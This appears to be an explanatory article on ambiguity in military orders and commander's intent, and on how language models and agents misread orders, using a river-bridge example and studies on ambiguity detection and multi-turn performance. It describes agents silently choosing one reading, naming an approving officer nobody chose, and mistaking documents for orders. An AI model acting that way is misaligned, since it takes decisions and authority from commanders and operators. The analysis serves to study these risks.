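# Ambiguous Orders and Commander's Intent in Military Use of Language Models and AI Agents

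## Military orders, commander's intent and the kinds of ambiguity

A military order is an instruction from a superior to a subordinate, given in speech, in writing or by signal. Armed forces write most of their orders in a mix of ordinary language and technical terms, which officers spend years learning to read. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. An agent is a language model with tools and memory, which let it carry out tasks in several steps, such as looking up a road network, running a simulation and sending a message. Military staffs now use both to help read orders, draft plans, pass on instructions and compare courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff prepares for its commander to choose from. A model can misread an order or write one that others misread.

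Human officers do both as well. Armies deliberately leave a great deal unsaid in their orders, which makes the problem harder than careless writing.

### What an order contains and what it leaves out

The U.S. Army and its NATO allies write a full operations order in five parts. *Situation* covers the enemy, friendly forces and the ground. *Mission* gives the unit's task and the reason for it in a sentence or two. *Execution* covers how the commander means to fight and what each subordinate unit must do. The fourth part, which the U.S. Army now calls *sustainment*, covers logistics. The last part, *command and signal*, covers who commands, from where, and over which radios.

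The commander's intent belongs in the execution part of an order. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) describes it as a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, meant to let subordinates keep working towards that result when the plan no longer fits and no new order has arrived. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it face to face when they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. During planning, the intent guides the choice between courses of action. Once the fighting starts, it also sets the limits of what subordinates may do on their own initiative.

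In practice, commanders follow the rule loosely. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision making, collected 97 intent statements and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander, training at Fort Irwin in California, devoted most of his statement to method, including which unit would block which hill. When a battalion commander later asked him what mattered, he answered impatiently in two sentences that were arguably clearer than the written statement.

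Commander's intent is central to mission command, a style of command that tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. Command and control, or C2, is the wider term for the exercise of authority over assigned forces and the systems and procedures for doing so. Prussian reformers developed the idea of mission command after Napoleon's victory at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first encounter with the main enemy force, and concluded that commanders should issue only the most essential orders. The U.S. Army's justification today is similar. It argues that no plan can account for every possibility, that no single person knows enough or decides fast enough to make every important decision in combat, and that the subordinate on the spot often understands the battle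 better than headquarters does. For example, a unit whose ordered route becomes impassable can choose another road if it knows why it is marching.

The gaps in orders are deliberate. A U.S. field regulation of 1905 contained the principle that "an order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". Current doctrine adds a stricter rule that orders should never repeat standing procedures or anything "commonly understood by the force". How much else they leave out depends on the operation. The landing phase of an air assault needs precise timing, while the ground plan that follows needs less detail. Commanders also weigh how well trained the unit is, how much they trust it, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the task is. The Army warns that shared understanding is perishable and that commanders cannot assume they have it.

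Ulysses S. Grant used this method in the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 he wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the interior of the enemy's country entered as far as possible, with all the damage to its war resources that Sherman could inflict. He did not set a plan of campaign, but asked Sherman to submit one. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and restated the purpose as he understood it, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Armies now call such a restatement a back-brief. Grant had left the route to Sherman, and he could tell from the reply that Sherman understood the purpose.

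An omission in an order is useful latitude when the commander would accept every option it leaves open, as Grant would have accepted any sensible route. An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions, and the ambiguity does harm when the commander would reject one of those readings. Underspecification is a related fault, in which the instruction omits information the receiver needs to act as the sender wants. The receiver often cannot tell these apart, because the text does not show whether the sender left a method open on purpose or forgot to write down a restriction.

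### Kinds of ambiguity

Words with more than one meaning are the most familiar source of ambiguity, and a technical vocabulary does not get rid of them. In the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023), "fix" is both a task in which a unit stops the enemy from moving out of a location and an obstacle effect that only slows an attacker down. "Reduce" can mean destroying an encircled enemy or opening lanes through an obstacle. By 2019 the U.S. Army was using "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a staff function. It found that leaders had formed differing expectations, and rewrote its manual on mission command partly for that reason.

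An order's sentence structure can make it ambiguous even when every word is clear. In "Destroy the radar and the command post east of the canal," the phrase "east of the canal" can apply to the command post alone or to both targets. If there is a radar on each bank, the two readings could lead troops to shell different places.

An order can also be ambiguous about what its words refer to. Words such as "it", "there" and "now" take their meaning from the situation, and the sender and receiver may not be in the same one. In the message "The recovery vehicle has reached the disabled tank. Pull it back now," "it" could be either vehicle. If the message has spent forty minutes in a queue, the receiver may also take "now" to mean a later time than the sender meant.

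Vagueness is different, since a vague word may have only one meaning and still lack a clear boundary. The Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the U.S. Air Force, teaches this by contrasting "Be on time for work" with an instruction to rally at the assembly point no later than 0800. In combat, commanders also usually remedy vagueness with a number. To avoid disputes over what counts as a small enemy force, a commander sets bypass criteria, which state the maximum size of force that subordinates may go around without asking.

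The order "Interdict the coast road" is underspecified. It can mean preventing, disrupting or delaying the enemy's use of the road, and the receiver does not know which is intended or for how long. The U.S. Army therefore requires anyone who assigns this task to state the exact effect and the duration.

The last kind is the hardest to catch because nothing in the text looks odd. The commander leaves the intent unstated, assuming everyone shares it. Suppose the order is "Keep the road open." A battalion that has spent a week evacuating its wounded along that road knows that ambulances go first, but a company that joined the battalion this morning does not, so it obeys the order as written and fills the road with ammunition trucks. The doctrinal rule against repeating what is commonly understood works well among people who share that understanding, but it leaves a newcomer with no sign that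 anything is missing.

### An order for a river crossing

A single short order can contain most of these kinds. The following one is invented, and it serves as the running example in the sections that follow:

> Secure the crossing by first light and be prepared to deny it to the enemy.

Suppose that a battalion commander sends this to a company near a road bridge over a river.

"Secure" has a stricter meaning in military doctrine than the everyday "get hold of". In the U.S. Army's tactics manual, it means keeping the enemy from damaging or destroying the troops, building or ground that the commander has told the unit to protect. The company must therefore protect the bridge from enemy direct fire and from artillery fire that an enemy observer can watch and correct. If the commander had written "control", the company would only have had to stop enemy ground forces from moving through. If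 the enemy already holds the bridge, the proper word for taking it by force is "seize". The company can secure the bridge without standing on it, provided that it can keep the enemy from occupying it or firing at it. The Army also expects the commander to state how long such a task lasts, by a time or an event. "By first light" is the deadline for having the bridge secure, but the order doesn't include an end point for the task.

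The smaller words are ambiguous as well. "Crossing" can mean a place or an act. *Operational Terms*, the U.S. Army's glossary, defines a deliberate crossing as the operation of getting troops over a river, so the company might be protecting a bridge or protecting other units while they cross. "First light" can mean the start of nautical twilight, when the sun is twelve degrees below the horizon, or what a platoon leader would call dawn, half an hour or more later. The deadline can also apply to the first verb alone or to both. If it applies to both, the preparations for denial must also be complete by first light.

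The word "deny" makes the order dangerous because its definition doesn't specify a method. The U.S. Army defines it as making it hard or impossible for the enemy to use something, including terrain and facilities, so it can apply to a bridge. The company could hold the ground and shoot, block the road with obstacles, or blow up the bridge, which is one of the Army's standard examples of a demolition obstacle. The word "secure" doesn't rule out demolition, because its definition concerns damage by the enemy. Armies do protect a bridge all night and destroy it in the morning when they are waiting for their last units to cross.

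In army usage, "be prepared" marks a contingency task, one that the unit plans for but may never carry out, so the company should not blow up the bridge on arrival. The order still leaves open what event would trigger denial and who decides that it has happened.

Doctrine already has terms for that decision. The U.S. Army calls an obstacle "directed" when a higher commander assigns it to a subordinate as a specified task. An obstacle is "situational" when the unit plans it in advance and executes it only if specific criteria are met. It is "reserved" when the commander restricts the authority to execute it because losing control of movement along that route would be disastrous for the battle or later operations. If the battalion commander had added that the bridge was a reserved obstacle and said who held the authority to execute it, the company would know whose order to wait for. Without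 that information, three readings are plausible.

| Reading | What the company prepares | Who may destroy the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it standing | Defensive positions, planned fires, obstacles that it can remove | Nobody |
| Destroy on order | The same, plus demolition charges under guard | The battalion commander or someone higher |
| Destroy on own judgement | The same, plus charges ready to fire | The company commander, if the enemy is about to take the bridge |

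Which one is right depends on a purpose that the order does not include. If the brigade plans to counterattack across the river the next day, a company that destroys the bridge has wrecked the operation. If the brigade is withdrawing and needs to stop a pursuit, a company that waits for permission over a jammed radio has failed, because it leaves the enemy an intact bridge. The same fifteen-word order fits both situations, but with one added sentence of intent ("we need this bridge for our own attack on Thursday"), the company would know which one it was in.

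Rules of engagement, the directives on when, where and how force may be used, would not necessarily help. As the U.S. Army defines them, they govern combat with other forces, and a company could follow all of them and still destroy a bridge its own side needed. Many of the order's other omissions are harmless. Where the company digs in and which platoon guards the far bank are matters of latitude, and a commander who specified them would only hinder the company.

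### How well people read orders

The most famous misread order in English-speaking armies was ambiguous about which guns it meant. On 25 October 1854, at Balaclava in the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan sent his cavalry a written order to advance rapidly to the front and try to stop the enemy carrying away the guns. From the heights, Raglan could see Russian troops removing captured guns from a line of small forts. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry from the valley floor, could not see them. The guns he could see belonged to a Russian battery at the far end of the valley. He questioned Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, and by the usual account Nolan flung out an arm and told him his guns were there. The Light Brigade charged the battery, and about 110 of its roughly 670 men died. Raglan and Lucan each thought it obvious which guns the order meant, but they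 could see different guns from where they stood.

Robert E. Lee's order at Gettysburg was vague, not misdirected like Raglan's. Late on 1 July 1863, Lee instructed General Richard Ewell to take the hill to which Union troops had retreated, if he found it practicable, and to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell looked at the hill, weighed the second instruction against the first, and did not attack. Union forces held the high ground for the next two days and won the battle. Historians still dispute whether an attack would have succeeded. A common explanation for Ewell's hesitation is that he had long served under Stonewall Jackson, whose orders left subordinates little discretion, and was not used to a superior who phrased a strong wish as an option. If that is right, Ewell was puzzled by wording that Lee meant to give him latitude.

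The best-known evidence of how often such failures happen is an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer, with four active-duty combat battalions (two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be prepared to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. They believed they were doing routine practice in writing orders.

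Each battalion's commanders were then tested with two situation reports. In the first, something had blocked the companies from their assigned task, but they could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the second, they had finished their task easily and had to choose what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide a decision in both cases. Each battalion commander described what he would expect his company commanders to do, and the company commanders separately described what they would do.

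Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 percent, matched their intent. The analysis then excluded six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 of 32, or 34 percent, which is the figure later writers usually quote.

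The quoted figure of 34 percent is correct, but it uses the strictest count. The three decisions that differed and still satisfied the battalion commander closely resemble the latitude that mission command is meant to allow. Including them raises the figure to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 decisions had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around 34 percent would run from about 20 to 52 percent, and they were not independent, since they came from sixteen people in four units.

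Some mismatches had causes other than misreading. Some company commanders made plain tactical errors, such as moving a company when there was no time and the enemy would have caught it on its flank. A few refused to act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned task after events elsewhere had made it pointless. Sometimes the battalion and company commanders defined the same doctrinal term differently, for instance "delay". The company commanders who matched their superior's intent had gone back to the intent statement in the battalion order, which those who missed it generally had not done. Time spent under the same battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference, although sixteen officers are too few to settle the point.

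The study provides a human baseline for situations that the researchers designed to break the plan. In those situations, trained officers who had a written statement of intent, a week to work on it and a chance to brief their plan back reached the superior's preferred decision between a third and a half of the time. The study does not measure how often officers misread a routine order, which is presumably much less often.

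### Language models and agents in military staffs

The largest known deployment of language models in an armed force is GenAI.mil, a website that the U.S. Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened in December 2025. It gives the department's military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, at first Google's Gemini, as a general tool for drafting, summarising and research. At launch it handled only unclassified material, which excluded classified operations orders. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

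Thunderforge is closer to the work of a planning staff. It is meant to use language models and agents to draft courses of action and test them in simulation. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, awarded the lead contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with U.S. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. Outside the United States, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. That system includes language models, and NATO listed planning among its uses, alongside intelligence and targeting. The public announcements of these programmes give no figures for how often a model misreads an order or drafts a misleading one.

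## How a language model reads an ambiguous order

Suppose the company commander at the bridge types the battalion's order into a language model and asks for a plan. The model receives the order as part of a longer text that may also include instructions from whoever set up the tool, a description of the ground and earlier messages. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

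When the reply gets to the bridge, "prepare charges" and "block the approach road" may both be likely to follow "The engineers will", since the order allows either. Once the software picks "prepare charges", the model calculates the rest of the reply from text that includes those words, so mentions of a guard for the charges and a firing point become more likely. The company commander gets a coherent demolition plan, and nothing in it shows that the other wording was nearly as likely.

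Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, describe this as implicit commitment to one interpretation, and they train models to list the possible interpretations instead. The commitment is easy to miss when the result happens to be harmless. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes instructions with verbs such as "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it. In some cases, which the study calls "safety-by-luck", the model took the less risky meaning and showed no sign of noticing the other.

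Training a model to follow instructions seems to strengthen its habit of settling on one interpretation. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Given ambiguous Chinese sentences, the base models tended to allow for several interpretations, while most of the instruction-tuned versions leaned strongly towards one.

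Asking the model to justify its plan may not recover the lost reading of the order. In a Modern War Institute article, Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, who work for the U.S. Army, describe an officer who worried about recommending a machine-made course of action to his commander without being able to say why. They write that a model will give reasons if asked, but that nobody yet knows whether those reasons are reliable.

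### What the staff officer knows

An officer who reads the same fifteen words has usually been present for much of what led up to them. She sat through the brigade briefing, knows whether the engineers drew explosives that afternoon, and may remember how this commander used "deny" last month. Armies rely on this shared background. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how mission command might extend to robots, cites Australian doctrine that makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everyone in the organisation understands the problem. Hawkins and his co-authors also point to the intuition that leaders develop in the field.

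A language model interprets an ambiguous order using the text it is given and what it learned in training. It may recall the manual's definition of "secure" better than a tired lieutenant would, but it doesn't have the briefing unless someone typed it in. Giving the model more of the unit's orders helps less than one might expect, because orders leave out what the force commonly understands, so the most useful facts are the least likely to be included.

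### How often the likeliest reading is wrong

Suppose that, among commanders who would send this order in this situation, 55 percent mean the company to destroy the bridge only on order, 30 percent mean it to keep the bridge standing, and 15 percent leave the decision to the company commander. Suppose also that the model assigns the three readings exactly these probabilities.

A model that always takes the most likely reading, which has a probability of 0.55, is wrong 45 percent of the time. No other way of guessing does better. If the model instead chose readings in proportion to their probabilities, it would be right in 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415 of cases and wrong in 58.5 percent. Even with a perfect estimate of what commanders usually mean, the model needs more information about this commander to get its error rate below 45 percent. A model whose probabilities do not match what commanders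 mean can do much worse. If it always favoured the third reading, it would be wrong 85 percent of the time.

The calculation also wrongly treats all errors as equal. A company that guards its charges and waits for an order can still hand over an intact bridge if the commander wanted one, but it loses that option if it blows the bridge on its own judgement.

Suppose the battalion commander sends the same order to four companies at four bridges and means the same thing each time. If all four use the same model, and it always takes the most likely reading, there is a 55 percent chance that they are all right and a 45 percent chance that they are all wrong. Four human commanders who each have a 55 percent chance of reading the order correctly, and who err independently, would all be wrong only about 4 percent of the time.

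| Outcome | Four companies, one model | Four independent readers |
|---|---|---|
| All read the order correctly | 55% | 9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 0% | 87% |
| All misread it | 45% | 4% |

In each column, an average of 1.8 companies are wrong, but headquarters is more likely to notice a mistake when the companies' requests differ. If two companies ask for explosives and two don't, somebody is likely to call, whereas four matching requests look like confirmation that everyone has understood.

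Real cases would fall between the columns. Officers attend the same schools and read the same manuals, so their errors are partly shared. A model's output varies from run to run, and the text accompanying the order would differ for each company. Still, units that use the same model would be more likely to make the same error than human subordinates would.

### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call the wider pattern "ambiguity collapse". It happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about and justify a meaning. The paper lists nine harms, at the level of the process, the output and the wider "ecosystem" of shared language. The last column below separates the paper's arguments from what researchers have measured.

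| Level | Harm | What goes wrong | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing other readings | Argument, with examples such as museum chatbots |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | People lose practice in reasoning through unclear cases | Other researchers' studies of learners |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers settle meanings that accountable officials used to settle | Real cases, including judges who consulted chatbots |
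| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Alternatives and borderline cases drop out of sight | Partly measured: models give few definitions of "democracy" |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgement replaces the user's and looks neutral | Partly measured: models differ on what "hate speech" means |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early reading hardens into the default | Argument and examples |
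| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Many systems settle a term in the same way | Argument, plus measured convergence on other tasks |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups receive different readings, or lose a vagueness that let them cooperate | Mostly argument and examples |
| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to leave a question open | Conjecture, partly by analogy with search engines and satellite navigation |

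The paper describes its contribution as conceptual and diagnostic, and its measurements come from studies it cites. None of those studies concerns military orders, and the taxonomy gives no figures for how often any of the harms occurs.

The concept also fits some orders poorly, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude terms that have one clearly correct sense in context. A commander who writes "deny" usually has one meaning in mind, and a model that guesses wrong has misunderstood him. The concept applies better when the commander left the order open on purpose. Lee, for example, let Ewell decide whether taking the hill was practicable. A staff tool that turned Lee's phrase into "attack at 1900" would have taken that decision away from Ewell, the general on the spot, even if attacking was the better choice.

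Two findings point in different directions on whether language models make the same errors. In one study, models asked for prominent figures in various fields named the same few people across languages. But when separately trained models applied written ethical principles to the same scenarios in an experiment, they disagreed in 85 percent of the scenarios on how to apply a principle about benefiting humanity. If these findings carry over to orders, units that share one model are the most likely to misread an order in the same way, and a second model from another developer might expose some of the errors.

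### Tests of whether models notice ambiguity

Researchers were testing models on ambiguity before armed forces deployed them widely. The 2023 benchmark AmbiEnt tested whether models could recognise and separate the meanings of sentences whose ambiguity affects what can be inferred from them. GPT-4 and the other models of the time did badly. Later tests have moved from single sentences towards how models respond to ambiguous requests.

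Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent of them, but the models nearly always answered when simply given the question. Even the Claude models, the most likely to ask for clarification, did so on only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful.

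The word "knowing" in the paper's title needs some qualification. Most of the models did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions, which they often called ambiguous too. If a model flags every question, it catches all the ambiguous ones, but its flags are useless as a warning. The models also attributed ambiguity to identity more often than people did, as when two people share a name, and to scope less often, as when a question about fighting in the First World War could concern a continent or a single battle. Scope matters in orders, where "the crossing" may mean a bridge or a two-mile stretch of river.

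Small models are poor at detecting ambiguity even when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). On text questions, they had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random ambiguous question above a random unambiguous one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Making small mechanical changes to each question's wording and checking whether the answers varied raised the best text score to 0.65, which is still weak. The researchers avoided having a model paraphrase the questions, because a model that rewrites an ambiguous sentence tends to choose one meaning. If a staff asks a model to tidy up an order before checking it for ambiguity, the rewrite could hide the ambiguity in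 the same way.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a 2026 paper by Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, tested stronger and more recent models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models ambiguous trivia questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user had one reading in mind, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. The paper calls a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question.

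| Task | Claude Opus 4.6, clean | GPT-5.4, clean | Most a silent guesser could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 30.5% | 31.8% | about 31% |
| Database queries | 37.6% | 36.0% | about 42% |
| Charts | 19.2% | 19.9% | about 33% |

The last column is calculated from the size of the datasets. The trivia set, for example, has 1,142 questions with 3,649 possible readings, and the simulated user intends each reading once. A model that picks one reading and answers without asking can match the user on only one reading per question, or 31 percent of the total. Both models scored almost exactly that on trivia. The low scores therefore come largely from answering without asking, on a test that weights every reading equally. Commanders do not intend every possible reading equally often, so these scores cannot be used as an error rate for orders.

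An order can also contradict itself, as Lee's order to Ewell nearly did. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of conflicting instructions, with no rule about which took priority. The models often recognised the conflict when asked about it directly, but they rarely mentioned it while doing the task and frequently favoured one of the two instructions.

All of this evidence comes from civilian tasks, and the tests built on military material are not built to score which meaning a model takes from an ambiguous order. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models with 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and U.S. military ethics regulations. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a staff's work and tests nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Li, Wang and colleagues removed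 between 20 and 80 percent of the tactical information or planted contradictory intelligence reports, and they report that performance fell severely as information was removed. But missing facts about the enemy are a different problem from an order with two meanings. Armed forces may have run tests with ambiguous orders without publishing them.

The civilian results may overstate or understate how well language models interpret military orders. Doctrine gives many verbs a fixed definition, which should make orders easier to interpret than trivia questions. But orders also leave out more, and the person who could explain them may be out of radio contact.

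### Orders that arrive in pieces

Orders rarely arrive complete. A unit may get a warning in the evening, the order at midnight and amendments until it moves. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when instructions arrive in pieces. They split up 600 complete instructions for six tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 percent compared with giving the whole instruction at once.

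Splitting the instruction did little damage by itself, since the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance when the researchers listed all the pieces in one message. When the pieces came one at a time over a conversation, the models' best runs were only 16 percent worse. The largest change was in consistency. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so an officer who sent the same messages twice could get a sound plan one time and a poor one the other.

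Laban and colleagues trace this to models that offer a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. Models also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. In the bridge example, the company commander might enter the order at ten, add at eleven that the brigade needs the bridge for its own attack on Thursday, and report enemy movement at one in the morning. The order's meaning depends on the message at eleven, but by then the model may already have written a demolition plan. That message also gets the least weight because it is in the middle of the conversation.

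The simulation is artificial, since few people reveal exactly one fact at a time. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the effect. The conversations were also easier than wartime orders in one way, because the missing information always arrived.

A model can also act on a change that the user proposed and then rejected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built a test called Intent-Eval from 414 of the tasks that Laban and his co-authors had used. The eight models they tested averaged 91.7 percent when they received the whole task in one message and 55.4 percent when it came in pieces. When it came in pieces and the user also proposed and then rejected a change, which should not affect the answer, the average fell to 47.4 percent. In a wider set of ten models, about 60 percent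 of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected idea. In one case the user suggested a wage of $0.90 per task instead of $0.80 and then withdrew the suggestion, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. If a staff discusses blowing up the bridge and then drops the idea, it stays in the conversation in the same way.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found a similar effect with agents. Across 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more superseded or withdrawn information. Telling the model the final, correct instructions improved results, but not to the level achieved with a single clear message.

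### Newer models and longer context

A reasonable reply is that newer models can take in far more text. A staff could give them the brigade order, the map overlays and a week of messages, and they may infer what the commander wants much as an officer would. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) supports part of this. It attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that performance improved considerably when a second component used past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

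The reply is correct in some areas. Intent-Eval reuses tasks from the 2025 study, so we can compare two generations of the same model family. Each cell gives the score when the instruction came in one message, then the score when it came in pieces.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 5, tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 78 → 66 | 97 → 88 |
| Database queries | 94 → 35 | 94 → 42 |
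| Choosing tool commands | 95 → 33 | 95 → 51 |
| Arithmetic problems | 85 → 70 | 95 → 65 |

Performance on code has improved a great deal, and GPT-5.6 Luna did better still, at 96 and 93. Performance on tool commands, which are closest to what an agent in a headquarters would issue, has improved too, but the newer model still got about half of them wrong. The comparison is rough because the studies used different simulated users, and the newer one scored only the final reply, while the older one stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. The newer study also limited the length of replies, including any reasoning, and tested lighter models than the developers' best. A flagship model allowed to reason at greater length might do considerably better, although the two reasoning models in the 2025 study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the rest.

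More context can also make a model less likely to ask for clarification. When Su and Cardie added relevant encyclopedia passages to their questions, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less. The passages seemed to act as a sign that an answer was available, and they did not make the models better at recognising ambiguous questions. The study used older models and trivia questions, but a long file of orders could plausibly have the same effect in the bridge case. A capable model may well find Thursday's attack if the file mentions it, and leave the bridge standing. But if the commander mentioned the attack only aloud at the briefing, it will not be in the file, and the file's length may make the model less likely to ask.

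## How agents turn an order into actions

A misreading in a written plan does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent shortens that delay because it can pass its reading straight to other software or to people. Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, lists four ways an agent turns plain language into action: writing code, sending structured requests to other software, operating a computer, and instructing people. In each case, the agent often has to produce something more specific than the order it received.

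### Four routes from words to action

Suppose the company commander at the bridge asks an agent for a warning if the enemy gets close to the crossing. The agent writes a short program that reads incoming sensor reports and sends alerts. The commander didn't say how close, so the agent picks 2,000 metres. The commander also didn't say how to treat unidentified vehicles, so the agent has the program ignore them. The program then applies both guesses to every report, and an unidentified column 500 metres away triggers no alert.

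This kind of error is hard to spot because the program still runs. Faulty code usually stops with an error message, and the agent can then repair it, but no message appears when the code is sound and the distance is wrong. Freestone recalls that from the 1960s programmers hoped to instruct computers in ordinary language, but failed mainly because of ambiguity and missing context. Beginners found it harder to spell out what a task involved and what would count as finishing it than to learn the vocabulary. A language model now spells this out for the user, who may not notice that it has done so.

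An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A request works much like a form. Suppose the engineers' scheduling software needs a target, an effect, a time and an approving officer, and the choices for "effect" are "obstacle" and "demolition". The order says "deny", which isn't on the list, so the agent has to choose one of the two. If the software rejects empty fields, the agent also has to enter an approving officer, and the company commander is the obvious candidate. The software can check that each entry is permitted, but not whether the battalion commander would have made the same entries. A "not stated" option would let the agent show what the order didn't specify, but many forms don't have one.

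An agent that operates a computer looks at images of the screen, clicks and types, as a person would. Freestone's example is a request to book an economy flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, around 7. The agent has to decide which Wednesday is meant, whether 7 means morning or evening, and how far from 7 is acceptable. Default values on the screen can also cause errors. If a transport-booking page opens with today's date and the agent leaves it there, it books a date that nobody chose. The agent also works through the user's own account, so its requests are recorded as the officer's, and it can do nearly anything that the officer's account allows.

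When an agent instructs people, it writes its guess at what an order means as ordinary prose. It might send the engineer platoon the message "Have the bridge ready to blow by 0540." Unlike a program, the platoon sergeant can ask what the message means. But the message is clearer than the order behind it, and the sergeant may never see that order, so little would prompt the sergeant to ask. Asking also doesn't always help. At Balaclava, Lucan asked about his order and the answer didn't clear it up.

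Models also do not reliably separate instructions from the other text they read, so an agent on any route can mistake a document for an order.

### Splitting the order among several agents

Scale AI, the lead contractor for Thunderforge, wants to divide planning and command work among many agents. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe teams of specialised agents that monitor the battlefield, draw up plans and test them in simulation. Commanders would set the intent and supervise instead of reviewing every item themselves. Tadross and Jonker write for the company that sells the system, and they give no performance figures. Freestone, by contrast, advises the Australian Army to prohibit agents from communicating with one another, partly because ambiguity could cascade from one to the next.

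Suppose a lead agent receives the order to secure the river crossing by first light and be prepared to deny it to the enemy. It tells a reconnaissance agent to look for enemy units that could reach the bridge before 0540, an engineering agent to prepare the bridge for demolition by 0540, and a logistics agent to deliver explosives by 0300.

Each task is a sensible reading of the order, but each contains guesses. The lead agent took first light to mean 0540, applied the deadline to both halves of the order and narrowed "deny" to demolition. It also ended the reconnaissance at 0540, although the order gives no end point. The guesses are harder to see because the tasks fit together well. If a staff officer checks the delivery of explosives against the engineering task, they match only because both come from the same reading of the order.

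The words "be prepared to" are especially easy to lose. In this invented example they disappear in three steps:

| Step | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion order | Be prepared to deny it to the enemy | Nothing yet, though the order never gave a method, a trigger or an authority |
| Lead agent to engineering agent | Prepare the bridge for demolition by 0540 | Other ways of denying the crossing |
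| Engineering agent's work order | Task: demolish bridge. Time: 0540 | "Prepare", and with it the chance that the demolition never happens |
| Message to the engineer platoon | Demolish the bridge at 0540 | Any sign that someone still has a decision to make |

A tired human staff could make any of these changes. The condition is lost partly because the work order has spaces for the task and the time but none for "only if". Dividing the work also separates the trigger from the action. The reconnaissance agent would detect an enemy force about to take the bridge, while the engineering agent handles the charges. Unless the lead agent explains why that sighting matters, the reconnaissance agent may file it as a routine report.

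### How losses add up

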